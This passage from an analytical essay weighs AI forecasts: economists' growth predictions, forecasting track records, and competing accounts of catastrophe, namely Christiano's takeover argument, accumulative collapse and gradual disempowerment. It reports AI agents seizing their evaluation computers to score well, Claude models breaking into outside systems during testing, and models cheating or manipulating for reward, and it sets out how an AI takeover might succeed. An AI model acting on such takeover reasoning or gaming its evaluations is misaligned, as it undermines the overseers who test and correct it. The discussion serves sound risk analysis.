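| Annual growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

The economists also expected growth of 2.5% in the years to 2030, and the other groups' forecasts were almost the same. That is above most official forecasts, which are close to 2%, but not far from recent growth. In the scenario where AI progresses rapidly, the economists' 80% interval for growth in 2050 runs from 1.0% to 7.0%, a range that includes both stagnation and a boom. The AI experts' median for the same scenario was 5.3%.

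The economists most often cited slow diffusion to explain why such capable AI would add so little, with electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents. Their forecasts are therefore partly based on the historical analogy and shouldn't count as separate evidence for it.

Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about how much AI would progress accounts for only 0.3% of the total variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about growth at a given level of progress accounts for 16%. Nearly all the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. The long-run forecasts show the same pattern. The median forecasts for growth in 2050 are 2.0% after slow progress, 2.8% after moderate progress and 3.5% after rapid progress. Weighted by the economists' average probabilities (39%, 47% and 14%), they come to about 2.6%. Becoming certain of rapid progress would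 raise that combined forecast by less than one point, so evidence that AI is progressing faster than expected can't settle the disagreement about growth.

### Objections to the survey

Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished the survey, which took about eight hours. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but weighting can't correct for a difference in outlook between people willing to spend a day forecasting AI's effects and people who aren't.

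The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have kept forecasts close to past trends. This matters most in the rapid scenario. If robots could do nearly any physical job in 2030 for no more than a human wage, companies would have about fifteen years to build more robots before the period the 2050 forecast covers. Growth of only 3.5% would then require either very slow adoption or bottlenecks that robots couldn't relieve. Both are possible, but a respondent who saw a chart of steady growth might have chosen a number without deciding which to expect.

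*Groupthink*, a blog post by a linguist who drafted it with AI help, objects that even the slow scenario is too optimistic. Later events have weakened that objection, but the post's criticism of the questions is stronger. To estimate the chance of rapid progress, respondents had to predict which scenario an imaginary panel of experts would choose in 2030. Members of the public were paid $30 to $40 for the whole survey, while economists were paid $100 an hour for at least five hours. The researchers also had to exclude incoherent sets of answers from their analysis of disagreement, including about 40% of the public's forecasts for growth and labour force participation in 2050. As the post points out, this favours people who are comfortable with statistics.

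*Groupthink* also raises the question of how median income can rise while workers' share of output falls. Economic growth is enough to explain this. In the rapid scenario, output in 2050 would be about 2.3 times today's, so workers' total pay would nearly double even with a smaller share. The median household's gain of only 24% is harder to reconcile with the other forecasts. Either respondents expected pay to become far more unequal, or they didn't check their dollar figures against their growth rates.

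### Has AI already overtaken the scenarios?

By late 2026, AI had already exceeded parts of the slow scenario for 2030, and in mathematics it resembled the rapid scenario. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. But OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, and Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

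AI progress in software is between the slow and moderate scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI completes about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced engineer eight hours, and in the moderate one it completes almost all jobs of up to five days. According to Todd, by April 2026 AI could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time in METR's tests. A system that reliable can probably complete much longer tasks half the time, so AI has probably passed the slow threshold, but completing almost all five-day jobs is much harder.

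Robots are further behind. The moderate scenario includes cars that can drive anywhere a person can and robots that can load a dishwasher in any American home as quickly as most people. Driverless taxis operate only in selected areas, and household robots still struggle in unfamiliar homes. It's unclear which scenario a panel would choose for a world where AI is superhuman at mathematics but robots are clumsy. Even so, the 39% chance that economists gave to slow progress now looks too high.

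Opinion may have been shifting during the survey. A separate expert panel answered a shorter version in February 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but the two groups' economic forecasts were similar. In November, economists told Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, that AI use was "wide but shallow" and that firms rather than technology set the pace of adoption, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

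Growth figures may not show who is right even in 2030. The economists' 80% intervals for average growth until then are 1.0% to 4.0% overall and 1.2% to 5.5% if AI progresses rapidly, so growth of 3% would fall within both. The use of AI at work should be more informative. The median economist expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030, or 24% if AI progresses rapidly. Todd puts AI's share of work at 5.7% by the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%.

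### Too slow on abilities, too fast on jobs

Earlier forecasters mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on long-term risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. But both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given a 21.4% chance, and superforecasters 9.3%, to the score that language models reached on MATH, a set of competition problems. For MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the figures were 25% and 7.2%.

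The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, but AI did so less than two years after the survey. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He finds that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen.

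Other predictions gave dates that were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site selects the loudest claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

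These records suggest that people underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated what it would do in workplaces, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between invention and diffusion. Todd agrees that AI has so far had no large effect on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected. But the records cover only a few years, and a forecaster can be right about the economy in 2026 for reasons that may no longer hold in 2040.

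AI may soon do much of the forecasting. Several models are already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on one benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *Groupthink* suggests including AI models in surveys like this one. The models could make thousands of forecasts cheaply. But their record also comes from questions that have already been resolved, so it doesn't show that they can forecast accurately as far ahead as 2050.

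### When people act on a forecast

People's belief in a forecast can make it come true or prevent it from coming true. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. If they had listened, hospitals would now be short of radiologists and would probably have bought AI faster. A forecast that only 55% of adults will be in the labour force could turn out wrong because it alarmed Congress into paying for retraining. Karger and colleagues partly allow for this by asking economists about policies separately. The median economist thought that retraining support would raise participation in 2030 by one percentage point after rapid AI progress. If the government adopts a policy, researchers can still test the forecast that assumed it, though they can't observe what would have happened without it.

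Guilbeault and colleagues think AI makes this problem worse for culture. Researchers can use AI to map texts and images by similarity, as Hao and colleagues did with scientific papers. Such maps have helped predict which scientific discoveries independent researchers will make at almost the same time. A language model trained on older material has also predicted the arguments that political partisans would make in later crises. But companies use the same technology to build chatbots and agents that take part in the culture. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that as AI measures the current state of a culture more precisely, the culture's future gets harder to predict, because the technology used to measure it is also changing it. They compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both a particle's position and its momentum.

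For example, a record label might use a model to detect that listeners increasingly like slow piano songs. If songwriters everywhere ask similar models what to write, they could soon produce so many piano songs that listeners tire of them, and no one could have predicted that reversal using data from before AI.

The comparison with physics is too strong if it implies that prediction must get worse. In the earlier model of Go players, everyone who consulted the AI system copied the same pattern, so the outcome became very easy to predict. AI makes culture less predictable when people use its forecasts to do something other than what it predicts, as a songwriter might to stand out. It isn't clear which tendency will be stronger over decades.

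### Can a probability of extinction guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think some forecasts are too weak for governments to use at all. Their example, in the July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of millions of drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics and observation. Forecasters of AI risk have no record of other civilisations that built advanced AI, and no comparable theory of AI. They have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that expressing it as a number makes speculation look like measurement.

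A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate about small probabilities, because testing those takes a great many questions. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If no disaster happens, the second forecaster looks better, but there was a 37% chance of that result even if the first was right. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to test, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

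Published figures can also depend heavily on definitions. In an MIT study from June 2026, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so readers can infer little about the chance of mass death from the headline figure.

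Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't treat an estimated 3% chance of extinction like a crash rate measured from past accidents, but that doesn't justify leaving the risk out of its decisions. A government that rejects a burdensome precaution is judging that the danger is too small, or the precaution too ineffective, to justify the burden, and that judgement is harder to examine if the government refuses to state a number.

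The same argument counts against confident forecasts of slow change, though less strongly. Forecasters can look at earlier general-purpose technologies, and each year's adoption figures can support or weaken the claim that AI will take decades to transform the economy. But there have been only a handful of such technologies, and none could do most cognitive work. Anyone who is sure that AI will follow the pattern of earlier ones until 2050 is also relying on personal judgement. The economists in the survey were less sure than their median suggests, with an overall 80% interval for growth in 2050 that runs from 0.4% to 5.0%.

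The case for a policy can also depend on change being slow. Narayanan's advice that governments should promote the diffusion of AI is easier to accept if officials will have decades to notice and correct mistakes. If AI spreads through the economy in five years, they may discover the mistakes only after schools, hospitals and courts have come to depend on it.

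## How do these accounts differ from arguments about catastrophe?

Officials who discover a mistake late can still correct it if they are still in charge. Paul Christiano thinks there is a high risk that AI will take over within three years, and that officials will then no longer be in charge. He means that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, even the American president, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano helped to invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He made his case in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, which Wiblin (2026) introduces and summarises in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

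### The argument for a takeover

The argument needs five premises:

1. AI will soon become far more capable, because AI systems will do the research that improves them.
2. Training doesn't reliably give these systems the goals that developers intend. It rewards high scores, so systems learn to want high scores, and some cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them.
3. Systems with such goals have a reason to take control from people, who could otherwise correct them or switch them off.
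4. If enough capable systems tried to take control, they would succeed.
5. People won't fix the training methods or slow down in time.

As evidence of rapid progress, Christiano cites a test made up of paid freelance projects that take people about ten hours. AI's success rate rose from about 2% to about 40% in a year, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He also thinks AI made more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks machine learning could see similar gains. Machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing, but it attracts much more money.

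Christiano's main evidence about goals is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation so that they would score well. He thinks the agents followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but grants that they didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence that training produces AIs that cheat than that such AIs will want to rule.

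An older idea, instrumental convergence, is supposed to fill that gap. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains that a system with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, a superintelligent system told only to make paperclips eliminates people because they might stop it. Such a system has a reason to seize power, but whether a real system acts on that reason depends on how it chooses its plans.

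Christiano points to hacking, political persuasion, robots and new weapons as ways AI systems could win against humans. He thinks that in four years there could be billions of systems that outperform the best humans at everything. He doubts that people will fix the problem easily, because penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Competition also puts any company or country that holds back at a disadvantage.

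Christiano says there would be a roughly even chance of a takeover if companies built AI as fast as they could, but he hopes the odds are much better because companies won't build it that fast. Infobae reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He presents all these figures as personal judgements. A 15% risk would be alarming, but it would leave an 85% chance that people still had to deal with the slower changes in work, culture and government.

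### Where the other accounts disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly reject the idea that capable systems would win. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think people can control AI systems without first giving the systems the right goals, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of what Christiano says about training.

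Farrell and Shalizi dispute an earlier step in the argument, because they deny that language models are self-motivated agents. But a takeover could also come from a system that relentlessly pursues a badly chosen goal people gave it.

Finnveden and his co-authors accept that AI could hold power permanently, but their lock-in scenario requires loyal AI systems, unlike Christiano's takeover scenario. Solving alignment would therefore prevent Christiano's takeover but make a permanent human dictatorship easier to build.

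The work on culture, knowledge and human evolution mostly neither supports nor challenges the five premises. A takeover would interrupt the changes this work describes, but the growing similarity of Go openings isn't evidence for or against a takeover. The persuasion experiments are an exception. AI's success against professional canvassers supports Christiano's claim about political power, and the tiny effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion counts against it.

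Economists who forecast slow growth disagree with Christiano less directly than they seem to. The bottlenecks they describe are spread across the whole economy, including kindergartens and building sites. An AI takeover would need rapid progress only in AI research and a few other fields, so it could happen while national output was still growing at 2%.

### Why weak links may bring harm sooner

Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. A country has to get better at nearly all of its essential tasks to become much richer, but an attacker can do great damage by disabling one. His example is someone using an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

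In the growth formula from earlier, damage to one task can lower output far more than an equally large improvement would raise it. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5. If AI makes one task 100 times as productive, output rises from 1 to 1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.001), or by 11%. If an attack cuts one task to a hundredth of its normal level, output falls from 1 to 1 ÷ (0.9 + 10), or by 91%.

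The loss lasts only until people repair the damage or find a way around it, so a day without electronic payments does far less harm than a year without them. Attacks have weak links too. Releasing a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Jones's point is therefore strongest for attacks carried out entirely through software, where one system can perform most of the steps.

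If attackers face fewer bottlenecks than producers, the dangerous uses of AI could arrive decades before the wealth does. That would leave less time to deal with those dangers than his other work might suggest. According to a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, published by Princeton (2026), weak links may delay explosive growth by 75 years, which may give humanity time to deal with inequality and AI's existential risks.

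### Many small failures and one blackout

Christiano's takeover is what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event ends or permanently cripples civilisation. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they are under constant surveillance. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. A more resilient society might recover, but in this one fragile markets crash, people distrust one another too much to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

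No AI system in Kasirzadeh's scenario seeks power, so objections to the idea of AI with its own goals don't apply to it. But the scenario is more convincing as a global catastrophe than as an existential one, because its last step, from a global crisis to a permanent one, is doubtful. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic does show how fast trouble can spread, but trade and travel later recovered, so it is poor evidence that a global crisis would be permanent.

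### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment in one category, "gradual loss of control", but the two end differently. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk scenario, institutions break down, whereas in gradual disempowerment they may work better than ever but no longer serve people.

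In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but the larger part, they argue, is that these systems have never been able to function without people. This dependence is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen an economy, state or culture that could.

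In the economy, firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by doing work that firms need. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, wages stop supporting that spending. Competition pushes firms to replace people with AI, because having people check every decision slows a company down. Students and employers then stop investing in skills that machines may soon have, which gives firms even more reason to use machines.

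At first people may lose only relative influence. They could live comfortably on dividends or a basic income while AI systems directed a growing share of spending and investment. Later they might become worse off in absolute terms, if AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy and producing what people need stopped being profitable. Owning shares might not protect them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with great wealth.

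Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Suppose workers pay 80% of a state's tax revenue. A strike by half of them would cost the state 40% of that revenue. If automation cut the workers' share to 5%, the same strike would cost 2.5%, and the government could ignore it. With AI police, the government would also no longer need officers' cooperation, as in the lock-in scenario. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway stayed democratic after finding oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change, but the Norwegian state still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

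Culture has also depended on people to carry it, so an ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. This roughly limits how harmful an idea can be and still spread. The limit weakens if AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

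People could try to use one of these systems to protect themselves from another, but Kulveit and colleagues think this often moves the problem to a different system. If automation takes away wages, voters may demand a basic income. The payments would replace the lost income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. If the state also protected people from manipulative AI content, it would gain power over what they could say and read. Companies that profit from automation could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising for more of it.

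Firms, officials and consumers can bring this about by following ordinary incentives, without a rebellious AI or a conspiracy. Making each AI system obey its owner would therefore not be enough to prevent it. "Gradual" means that there is no sudden break, but the change could still be fast. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put a 40% chance on humanity ceding control between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction.

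Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Governments could also require human oversight, tax AI revenue, speed up democratic processes and give citizens AI delegates that argue for their interests. But the more money a limit on AI costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

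The account of incentives is persuasive. The claim that the loss would be permanent is weaker, since it requires every major country to suffer that loss and none to recover. Locked-in AI enforcement could make the loss permanent, but ordinary competition might not.

### Would people really put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both gradual scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that counteracts the harm. People in these scenarios put up little resistance as their influence shrinks, but historically people have fought back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike over AI, activists staged hunger strikes, and others tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data.

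Jedlička also thinks the scenarios leave out how people interpret events. If workers blame AI for layoffs that bad management caused, for example, their anger at AI will still affect elections. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and money depend on AI companies, in conflict with a movement of people displaced by AI. He expects different outcomes in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ, so he doubts that the whole world will move in one direction.

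Jedlička's term "social singularity" adapts the idea of a technological singularity, a threshold beyond which AI transforms everything. A social singularity is a sharp break in society that happens because people expect that threshold, whether or not AI ever reaches it. For example, if most voters in 2029 became convinced that AI would take their jobs within two years, they might hold a general strike and elect a government that closed the largest data centres. Their reaction would then have kept the prediction from coming true. He reserves the term for reactions strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so an ordinary protest wouldn't count. Such a reaction could also speed AI up, for instance if governments believed the threshold was near and raced to reach it.

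Kulveit and colleagues have a partial reply, because they do discuss resistance. They expect AI surveillance to help governments stop unrest before it grows, and they argue that regulation can backfire by moving the problem around. The history also only partly supports Jedlička, since the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. He accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that disempowerment might continue for a long time before any revolt began.

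Timing probably matters more than whether people resist at all. A strike is powerful only while employers need the strikers. In the chair town, workers earned most just before the last task was automated, so they would have had little reason to revolt while they could still win. Kulveit and colleagues include a similar forecast in which wages rise and then collapse. Anticipation is the best answer to this problem, because people who foresee the collapse can act while they still have some power. Jedlička is right that the gradual scenarios leave out anticipation, but he doesn't specify when it would be strong enough to work. His critique identifies other possible futures but doesn't show that disempowerment is unlikely.

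### Restricting AI or preparing for it

The scenarios call for different policies partly because they disagree about what is changing and how long people have to respond.

| Account | What changes | Speed | Can people reverse it? | Main evidence | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | AI systems' abilities and goals | Months to a few years | No | Rapid progress, and models that cheat or break into computers | Slower development and shared safety rules |
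| Accumulative collapse | Connected institutions | Years of erosion, then a sudden break | Yes, until the trigger | Failures that spread through markets and power grids | Monitoring across many sectors |
| Gradual disempowerment | How much institutions need people | Years to decades | Less and less easily | States that live on oil revenue | Limits on AI's authority and stronger democracy |
| AI as normal technology | Work and organisations | Decades | Mostly | Earlier technologies and adoption surveys | Resilience |

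Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and rules they need to stop later, when stopping matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions. Their May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks some AI products may be so dangerous that governments shouldn't let companies sell them.

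Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise an office or wait for a regulator. But they argue that restricting access to AI works badly. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best. To gain more than a few months, governments would have to restrict those models too, and perhaps license every release. They fear that these powers would keep growing with each new technology.

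They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. When worms spread across the early internet and caused billions of dollars of damage, software companies improved their products, released patches and paid people to report flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Automated tools for finding flaws were freely available to attackers too, but defenders could use them better because they had fuller access to their own systems. Against biological attacks, suppliers could screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments could track dangerous materials.

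Narayanan and Kapoor expect danger to schools, hospitals and power grids, and they admit that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. That weakens their case, because their policy protects people only if governments carry it out. Restriction could also fail if a single discovery made models cheap to train.

Resilience suits harms that happen repeatedly and leave people able to learn from them. After a successful takeover, nobody would be able to fix what went wrong. So if the risk Christiano describes is real, the case for slowing down doesn't depend on how well society copes with ordinary hackers. But even a short delay is more useful if defenders take advantage of it. Three months of early access to a new model could let a hospital's software supplier fix flaws before criminals found them, and Narayanan and Kapoor support that kind of head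 start. Neither resilience nor delay does much about gradual disempowerment, because even a perfectly secure company can stop needing people.

The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with the *AI 2027* team. According to an AI-generated abstract of the article, both sides regard alignment as unsolved. They also support several measures that a government could start on without deciding which forecast to believe. They want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, require openness and independent audits, help governments track AI development, prevent AI systems from improving themselves unmonitored, and let useful AI spread through the economy.

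### Does each side distract from real dangers?

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, testing the charge that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. Participants in the United States and Britain saw news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, or emphasised its benefits. They were much more worried about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe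 but no less worried about present harms.

This is good evidence that neither worry reduces the other, at least shortly after people read a headline. It doesn't show whether the two compete for money or political time. A parliamentary committee that spends ten hours on extinction can't spend those hours on biased hiring software, even if its members worry about both. But some rules, such as independent audits, could help with both problems.

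Warnings about extinction may also be too weak to displace other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. This is a problem for campaigners who want governments to prevent an AI takeover, since their main fear may be the one least likely to persuade voters.

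The opposite criticism is that calmer accounts make people complacent. The AI Futures Project accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of treating some risks as too speculative, or not immediate enough, to prepare for. They reply in the guide that "normal" doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about. They think AI's social effects are hard to predict, which makes governments' job harder and is another reason to invest in resilience. An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's could test this criticism by showing people articles that predict slow change and then asking which precautions they would pay for.

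A more specific worry is that the normal-technology view directs attention to the wrong stage. The guide says that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so we needn't worry as much about how fast its abilities improve. But the agents that took over OpenAI's evaluation computers, and the Claude models that broke into outside systems, did so during testing, before any customer was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that connecting a model to real computers already counts as deployment, and that better isolation would have prevented these incidents. In that case, their advice to focus on deployment has to cover what companies do with unreleased models in their own laboratories.
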